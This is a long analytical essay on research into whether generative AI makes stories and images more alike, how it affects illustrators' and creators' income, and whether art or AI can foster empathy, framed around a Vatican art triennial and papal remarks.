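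Suppose a program scores three stories for "sea" and "danger" and gives A (4, 3), B (3, 4) and C (0, 5). Drawn as arrows, all three have length 5. The similarity between A and B is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0.60 for A and C and 0.80 for B and C, so the average across the three pairs is 0.79.

Now suppose C's author takes an AI suggestion about a shipwreck, which moves C to (3, 4). The average rises to 0.97. C may have improved, but the three stories now offer readers less variety.

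The result also depends on which network measures the distance between images. In *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), GPT and Gemini models imitated works of contemporary art, and five networks measured how far 36 imitations were from the originals. Their measurements had an average correlation of only about 0.37, where 1 would mean full agreement, so two pictures can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

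### Better stories, but more alike

Much of the current research builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone or to have the option of using either one story idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

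Writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than people who worked alone. Usefulness here meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could become a published book. The gains went mainly to people who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, while the most creative writers gained little.

The stories in the AI groups also resembled one another slightly more. A story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale when writers had access to one AI idea, and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. Doshi and Hauser note that the first increase is 10.7% of the range of scores among stories written without AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites it as a 10.7% rise in similarity, which makes the effect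 sound much larger than it was.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers as a whole get a narrower choice. A similar pattern appears in chess, where no text is generated. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but their opening moves became more alike. When many people take advice from one source, that may be enough to make their choices more similar.

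Gaps in variety are larger when a model does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. This is useful evidence about unedited machine text, but weaker evidence about a writer who borrows one idea from a model.

### Stormy lighthouses

The best-known experiment with pictures took people out of the process. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Each run went through 100 rounds.

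The researchers began with 100 sentences chosen to be as different from each other as possible. They ran each one at seven "temperatures", settings that control how much chance affects LLaVA's choice of words, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. Its pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious room with a red colour scheme.

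A program sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperature settings, which add randomness, made the runs vary more along the way, but they ended with much the same scenes.

This fits Leo's worry, but the paper overstates the result by saying all the runs ended in nearly identical images. Some of the 12 groups are very broad, such as "sports and action imagery" or landscapes and animals. The researchers also told LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which probably encouraged storms and cathedrals, and the 50-word limit forced it to drop details.

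The image generator may not have been the main cause. When the team tried four generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from one step to the next, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that another loop of this kind also settled quickly. From the second round, similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75. This shows only that each run stopped changing much, and each could have settled on a different picture.

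Few artists work like this. The widow who spent six months on a picture of her kitchen would have rejected any version that turned into a lighthouse. Hintze and his colleagues also point out that stories passed from person to person, as in the game of telephone, drift towards familiar forms. They think interaction and feedback help people keep their variety.

Evidence from working artists is more mixed. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. People who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work, and viewers marked it as a favourite more often. Their subjects became less novel on average, but their most novel subjects became more novel. In visual style, both average and peak novelty fell.

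### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer ones are more varied by giving the same prompts to 68 language models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Some prompts came from a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a shoe, and another 100 were open-ended requests from real users.

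The team compared models that different companies released around the same time. On the creativity test, the average distance between their answers (1 minus cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the users' requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend went in the same direction in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different selection of models.

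The larger drop may partly reflect newer models writing lists in more similar ways, because the researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding and did not control for length. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the result needs some caution. Still, a user who asks a second company's chatbot for a fresh idea now seems somewhat less likely to get one. Patel and colleagues suggest that shared training data and distillation (training one model on another's output) may be hidden influences.

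Image generators have a similar problem. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that their pictures often lack variety. It proposes a test in which people look at many pictures made from a prompt such as "an image of an apple" and judge how much a feature like colour varies.

### The model, its settings or its users

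Wan and Kalman think AI makes stories more alike mostly because of how people use it. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every idea on a given topic came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman instead had GPT-4o write story plots as ten invented people, such as Carlos, a Caribbean man who loves comedy. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from the original prompt. The stories people then wrote with help from the varied plots were, as a group, at least as diverse as those by people who worked alone.

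The comparison of plots isn't quite fair, because the original prompt went to an older model, GPT-4. Each persona also wrote its plots as one list, which makes repetition easier to avoid than in 30 separate requests. But the finished stories matter more, and they show that AI help does not have to make a group's writing more alike.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested more ways of sharing the work. Their participants wrote very short stories or proposed creative explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. The researchers then calculated how diverse a population's work would be if a share *x* of its members used AI:

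D(x) = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × C

Suppose the average difference is 0.6 between two works made without AI, 0.3 between two made with it, and 0.7 between one of each. If a fifth of people use AI, the average difference between any two works rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.62, because AI works differ more from non-AI works than non-AI works differ from each other. If half use it, the average falls to 0.575, and if everyone does, it falls to 0.3. A small group of artists who experiment with AI could therefore make art more varied, even if universal use would make it less so.

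With a single model, diversity among the texts generally fell as more people used it, most steeply when they copied its answer. The decline was usually smaller when the researchers used five models from different developers and a range of personas. When everyone got ideas from one model but did the writing themselves, the explanations were more diverse than those by people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. These results are projections, since the researchers mixed texts from separate groups and did not observe people choosing whether to use AI.

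*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding one person to a writing process that AI otherwise carried out. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. With 333 participants and 427 stories, the study found that all-AI stories were more creative but less diverse than all-human ones. A human planner increased diversity without lowering creativity, and the gain remained after all the AI's later revisions. Human revisers also increased diversity, but raters found the results less creative.

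People can improve AI pictures too. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people rated the creativity of images. They rated visual artists' images highest, followed by non-artists' images, AI images made with substantial human guidance and, last, AI images made with little guidance. The AI images made with substantial guidance came close to the non-artists' work.

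These experiments suggest that the models tend towards the familiar, but that users can counteract much of this tendency. Doing so takes effort, and people often use AI to save effort. Mixing models from several companies can also help, though it may become less effective if their answers keep converging. Leo is therefore reasonable to warn of this danger, but the evidence does not show that art as a whole has already become more alike. Most of the evidence comes from short texts by people who are not professional artists.

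### Measured losses of work

The office worker who used AI to generate a picture for a bereavement leaflet might once have bought a stock photograph or paid an illustrator. Studies of online markets show that many customers have also chosen AI instead.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that after image generators became widely available, advertisements on a large freelance platform for image work such as graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% compared with those for jobs that AI could not easily do. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that after the launch of ChatGPT, freelancers in the most affected writing occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. There was a similar pattern for image work after the release of image generators.

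The percentages measure different things. Clients may stop advertising jobs but still hire illustrators privately, and freelancers who lose one kind of work may find another. Both studies cover only the first period after the tools appeared, when image generators still rendered hands and lettering poorly.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began to accept AI pictures (*Generative AI in Equilibrium*, 2025). The number of images for sale rose sharply and buyers purchased more, but the number of human-made images fell as sellers who didn't use AI left or uploaded less. Buyers gained from the wider choice, while many photographers and illustrators faced more competition for each sale.

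Academic researchers wrote all three studies, but the main surveys of illustrators come from organisations that represent them and campaign on AI. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the illustrators who replied, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. In a 2025 survey by the Association of Illustrators, also British, about a third reported losing work.

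The shares may be too high for the profession as a whole, because illustrators who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey and can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. But illustrators can also lose commissions they never hear about, which would make the shares too low.

In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of British novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. A larger share, 51%, thought it likely that AI would replace their work entirely in the future.

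### Forecasts

The most widely reported figure on artists' income, a loss of up to 24% by 2028, is a forecast. It comes from the new edition of UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, which was published in February 2026 and covers more than 120 countries. ArtDependence reported it under the headline *Creators Face Revenue Losses of up to 24% by 2028* (2026). The title of UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) makes the loss sound like a finding, but the article describes it as a projection.

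UNESCO's forecast may have come from an interested party. In 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, published a study it had commissioned from consultants. The study put the same shares of revenue at risk by 2028, 24% for music creators and 21% for people who work in film and television, which suggests that UNESCO relied on it.

*Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI*, a summary by the German music rights society GEMA, quotes the study's forecast that creators will lose "on two fronts" if regulation stays the same, because AI companies use their works without paying and AI output then competes with them. CISAC's president, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, welcomed the study as a guide for lawmakers. CISAC's members would benefit from the licensing rules that such a forecast supports. That is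 a reason to check the forecast against actual royalty payments when the 2028 figures arrive, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

The forecast also has little bearing on most of the artists in the triennial. It covers income from music and audiovisual work, whereas Jeremy Frey, for example, sells baskets. Image generators compete most directly with pictures that customers need for a practical purpose and would accept from almost anyone. A generated image can't replace one of Frey's baskets for a collector who wants one. But many artists fund their own projects with commercial illustration or design, so AI could still hurt gallery art by taking away that income.

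Leo's January warning was about a risk, and the measured losses are large enough to justify it, though they fall well short of showing that AI has dismantled the creative industries. The market studies mostly cover generators from 2022 and 2023, so they may understate the effect of current ones on illustrators.

### What the triennial does for artists

In October the pope told artists that promoting education, science and culture is impossible without "improving the lives of men and women who are engaged in these activities", repeating a sentence from his speech at UNESCO the week before. The English version sounds like a call for better conditions for artists, teachers and scientists.

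The Italian text of the UNESCO speech, in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (Leo XIV, 2026), is broader than the English translation. It refers to promoting the life "dell'uomo e della donna, che ne sono protagonisti" (of man and woman, who are its protagonists). Just before this, Leo quotes John Paul II's statement that people live a truly human life through culture, so he was most likely speaking about human beings in general, not artists' pay. The sentence comes closer to a commitment to artists when it is quoted to a room of them in the English translation.

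The triennial could be one way to honour that commitment. In its press release, the Dicastery for Culture and Education lists "commissioni" among the project's activities, alongside exhibitions, publications and public programmes. The Italian word can also mean committees, but the dicastery's Portuguese version uses "encomendas artísticas", which can only mean commissions of art.

The organisers do not say, for either version, how many works they commissioned, who paid for them or what the artists received. João Modé made his clay floor for the basement in Rio, so it was probably commissioned. Sidival Fila and Sónia Gomes sent new works to Boston, but they may have made them for sale or for another show. Many of the other works are older, and if the artist has died, any loan fee would go to an owner or an estate.

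The donations page of Universidade Católica Portuguesa doesn't mention payments to the exhibiting artists either. They may well have received fees, since exhibitions often pay artists without announcing it. A Vatican exhibition can also help artists win later commissions or sales. But exposure doesn't cover a studio's rent, and artists who are losing commercial work would have good reason to ask the organisers what they pay.

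## Can art teach empathy, and can a machine supply it?

The triennial's organisers expect its shows to benefit visitors. Boston College describes empathy as a human capacity that people can exercise and cultivate through art, while the encyclical says that AI only simulates it. Psychologists have tested both ideas in experiments, though more often with short stories and chatbots than with sculpture.

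### Kinds of empathy and how to measure them

Suppose a friend tells you that her father has died. You may feel some of her grief yourself, which psychologists call emotional empathy. You may work out that she is more angry than sad. This is cognitive empathy, and it overlaps with "theory of mind", the ability to infer what other people think and feel. You may also care about her and want to help, which is empathic concern, or compassion. These can occur separately, as when a swindler reads people well but doesn't care about them, or a nurse cares for a patient without sharing the pain.

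The triennial's organisers want all three kinds of empathy. Tolentino treats empathy as a form of knowledge, which is closest to the cognitive kind. Sheila Gallagher hoped that visitors to the Boston show would feel close to the people in the works. The show's theme is accompaniment, which is concern put into practice.

The most common test in this research is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of actors' eyes and choose a word for each, such as "sceptical" or "joking". The test has right answers, so people can't improve their scores by flattering themselves. But recognising an expression is only a small part of understanding someone, and the test isn't very consistent. In *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*, Japanese researchers divided the photographs into two sets and found that people's scores on the two correlated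 at only 0.30, which is much lower than it should be for two halves of a good test.

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure feelings and concern. In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, for example, people rate how well each of 28 statements describes them, including statements about taking other people's point of view. The answers show how empathic people think they are, or would like to be. Whether someone helps a stranger or gives money away is better evidence of concern, but fewer studies measure it.

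### Reading fiction

The best-known experiments on art and empathy used fiction. In *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (2013), the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported five experiments in which people read short texts and then took tests such as identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. In the second, 114 people read three excerpts of literary fiction, three of popular fiction or nothing, according to CultureCase (2014). Readers of literary fiction scored higher than the others. Kidd and Castano described the gain as temporary, but news reports soon suggested reading a few pages of a good book before a date.

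Three independent research groups then repeated the experiment with 792 people and the same passages, by writers such as Don DeLillo and Lydia Davis. In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind* (2016), they reported no significant advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading. Kidd and Castano objected that the groups had kept participants who hadn't properly read the texts. The groups answered, in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves*, that the original pattern did not appear even in Kidd and Castano's own reanalysis of the data.

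A larger project also failed to reproduce the result (Science in the Classroom, *A point to reading*). It repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals Science and Nature, using samples that averaged about five times the original size, and reproduced 13 of the findings, as the Center for Open Science reported in *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Kidd and Castano have pointed to successful replications, including one of their own (Fradera, *Three labs just failed to replicate the finding that a quick read*, 2016).

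Pooling all the experiments gives a fairer picture than counting successes and failures. In *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024) combined 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants. Reading fiction improved cognitive scores by 0.14 overall, with 0.16 for empathy and 0.15 for theory of mind. These effects are measured in *g*, which is almost the same as the *d* used in the label experiments. An effect of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen fiction reader would score higher than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 54% of the time.

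The overall effect was 0.23 when the comparison group read nothing but 0.10 when it read nonfiction, so some of the benefit may come from reading of any kind. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, found a larger effect of 0.27 for cognitive empathy and theory of mind, but pooled only 12 studies in all, so the estimate from 70 experiments deserves more weight.

If fiction trained empathy as exercise trains a muscle, more reading should produce a larger gain. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir had good reason to expect this, because their meta-analysis, *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (2018), had found a benefit from short texts. *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes* (Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer trial they then ran with others. They randomly assigned people to read fiction, read nonfiction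 or give up reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, a total of 15 hours.

Among the 210 people with complete results, fiction readers did no better than the other groups on theory of mind, empathy or social life. The nonfiction readers, who read texts on subjects such as natural science, scored higher on empathy than the people who gave up reading. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit from fiction. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) also had 104 people read a whole book over seven days, and found no difference between the groups then or a week later.

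These results fit a short-lived effect better than a trained skill. A story may briefly put people in the mood to think about other minds. People who have read a lot of fiction do score slightly better on such tests, but that could be because empathic people enjoy novels.

### Looking at art

Research on visual art gives some support to Tolentino's idea that a work carries somebody's inner life. *A Personal Perspective on Psychology of Aesthetics and the Arts* describes a study that asked student artists what they felt while making their works and what they wanted viewers to feel. Viewers felt the intended emotions more than other emotions and could guess which ones the artist had in mind. The researchers later repeated the result at the Venice Biennale. These findings concern empathy during a visit, and as of 2023, according to the same article, researchers had yet to test whether engaging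 with art over time makes people more empathic in general.

The exhibition most like the triennial's was held in a former prison in Florence and was about the objects and secret signs that political prisoners made under Argentina's dictatorship. For *Art-induced psychological well-being* (2025), Castellotti, Gragnoli and colleagues gave 92 young adults a guided tour, with questionnaires before and after. Participants reported more empathy and compassion after the tour, especially those who had started low.

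That pattern could appear even if the tour had no effect, because people who score unusually low on one day tend to score nearer the average the next time. All 92 people took the tour, so there was no comparison group to show how much scores would have risen without it. They had also volunteered for a study of art and neuroscience and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

In *How Lasting is the Impact of Art?*, Pelowski, Cotter and colleagues questioned people before and after they visited an exhibition at Vienna's Dom Museum, which belongs to the Catholic archdiocese. After the visit, people reported less xenophobia and more willingness to accept refugees. A second group of 41 visitors recorded their thoughts and actions on a phone app every day for two weeks. Daily records are a good way to look for lasting change, but 41 people are too few to reliably detect an effect as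 small as fiction's. Klaus Speidel, one of the researchers, had also curated the exhibition, and according to TRT Balkan, the curators had said they wanted to "bring about positive change".

Teaching people to look at art has not clearly helped either. In *A study of the effect of a visual arts-based program* (Yang and Yang, 2013), 110 medical trainees in Taiwan took a four-hour course on interpreting paintings, including pictures of illness and suffering. Their scores on a questionnaire about empathy with patients did not change significantly.

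Museums have tried to measure empathy. The Minneapolis Institute of Art added questions about emotions and perspective-taking to its visitor surveys for three exhibitions, including one about the police shooting of Philando Castile (American Alliance of Museums, *Empathy Interventions*, 2021). An exit survey can show that a work moved people, but not that they became better at understanding others.

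The most lasting effect came at a Holocaust museum, where researchers had some visitors make art about their reactions, write about them and discuss them in a group. Their empathy increased immediately, and their emotional response was still present a year later, but they did not become more active in social or political causes. Most of the triennial's exhibits are only meant to be looked at, but a few of its events resemble the museum study, such as the meal that Lucky Pierre planned to cook with people who work in prisons and the walks that Deb Todd Wheeler designed for mourners.

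### Replies from a machine

AI has done surprisingly well in studies of written comfort and advice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment in which health professionals compared answers by doctors and by AI to medical questions posted online, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found the AI answers more empathetic. The doctors were answering strangers for free and may not have taken much time over their wording. But in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, raters judged AI replies more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

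The result depends on who people think is replying. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in total. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them a person had written it. Those who believed this found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it made them feel better. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

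Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the writer and the label separately, so their experiment helps to explain how both findings can be true. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had found them convincingly human. After excluding people who misremembered their instructions, they had ratings from 641 participants. These are some of the averages on a five-point scale:

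| Does the writer seem to... | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect the person's emotional state? | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| have felt or lived through something similar? | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| want to engage with empathy? | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

In the first row, the AI's wording adds 0.60 points and the AI label takes away 0.20, so the AI advice still scores higher. In the second row, the wording gives the AI no advantage, and its advice scores slightly lower. The label differences in this experiment and the wording difference in the second row were small enough to be due to chance, but the label differences point in the same direction as those in Rubin's much larger set of studies.

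The size of each effect depends on the situation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on feeling heard in which the two effects cancelled out, so people who knew who had replied felt equally understood by AI and by a person. The label may matter less to someone rating advice for an imaginary friend, as in Festor's experiment, than to someone who has just described their own trouble.

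So a machine can supply words that comfort people and make them feel understood. These ratings don't show that the AI understood anyone correctly, since a reply can seem perceptive and be wrong. They also don't show that it shared a feeling, which depends on whether models feel at all. Leo's phrase "simulate empathy" is compatible with all of these results, but simulated empathy can still help people.

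The result closest to art comes from a 2024 study, cited by Festor and colleagues, in which readers found stories by people more empathic than stories by AI, regardless of who they thought had written them. But the models in these studies are at least two generations old, so newer ones may have caught up.

### The desire for human company

Leo worries that people who get used to simulated company may lose the desire for real company. Wenger and colleagues tested something close to this. Participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and each time picked a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI".

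In the first three studies, people chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies more highly than the human ones. The gap was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, and about 0.2 when the human replies had been selected for quality, including some by crisis responders. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort.

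People in these experiments evidently still wanted a person, even when they preferred the machine's words, which is evidence against the idea that good simulated empathy quickly destroys the wish for human contact. But they chose the AI about four times in ten, and none of the studies followed anyone for months. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year might choose differently. Many people could already be affected, since Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the UK had used it for emotional support.

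The evidence points more clearly to another danger, that people will stop trusting each other's messages. In Rubin's studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic, though nobody had suggested it to them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice from a human doctor working with AI about as unempathic as advice from AI alone. Both scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human.

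Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, sees this as a hidden drawback of relying on AI (British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*). If people assume that AI wrote every condolence message, even a sincere one will comfort them less. A friend who wants to be believed may have to call or visit, and Leo would presumably welcome that personal contact.

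### Is empathy worth teaching?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his 2016 book *Against Empathy* that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to doing right. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We empathise more with people who are attractive, nearby or like us, and our empathy doesn't grow with the number of people suffering, so one named child moves us more than a thousand unnamed ones. In an experiment he cites, people who had imagined the feelings of a very sick girl were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason instead.

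The Boston video "Final Meals" invites visitors to feel for prisoners whom Texas executed, but it doesn't show what the people they murdered liked to eat. A visitor could leave feeling strongly about the death penalty without having better reasons for those feelings.

The best reply to Bloom is that he criticizes only one kind of empathy. Chang cites research in which people's sensitivity to injustice was linked to understanding others and feeling concern for them, but not significantly to sharing their feelings. This supports Bloom's criticism, but it also supports Tolentino, who follows Edith Stein in saying that we never feel another person's pain as that person does. The triennial also draws attention to prisoners, migrants and mourners, who usually get less of it than they need. Feeling can make people notice someone they have overlooked, even if they then need rules and numbers to decide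 what that person is owed.

Bloom's objection can also be used to argue for machines. Festor and colleagues cite his work to support the idea that simulated empathy might avoid the limits and favouritism of human empathy. A chatbot can answer the thousandth lonely person as patiently as the first, but that doesn't settle who should get a scarce bed or a visa, which is the kind of decision that worries Bloom.

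### A study for Venice

Researchers could test whether visitors to the triennial gain any empathy, and the exhibition planned for Venice would be a good place to try. They should invite applications for free tickets, then randomly assign half the applicants to the triennial and half to a contemporary art show of similar length that has nothing to do with empathy. Comparing visitors with people who stayed away would not be enough, because people who like art tend to be more empathic already.

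The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth finding, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. If art works about as well as fiction (*d* = 0.14), each group needs 800 people. If it works twice as well, 200 per group are enough. The Florence study had 92 people in total.

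Researchers could test understanding by asking participants to watch videos of strangers describing something difficult and rate how each speaker felt from moment to moment. They would then compare these ratings with the speaker's own. To test concern, they could have a charity with no visible connection to the exhibition ask everyone for a small donation or an hour of help. Both tests should take place a month or more after the visit, when any passing mood has worn off.

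A third group of 800 could see AI images on the same subjects, labeled as AI-made. That would test the Vatican's claim about human art more directly than anything in the seven exhibitions. If both sets of pictures had the same effect, their subjects would matter more than whether a human made them.

The organisers do not appear to have announced a visitor study, and Boston College's page about its show doesn't mention one. The college would be a good place to look for advice, because Maria Eugenia Panero, who led the failed replication with 792 readers, was a doctoral student there at the time, according to Fradera.
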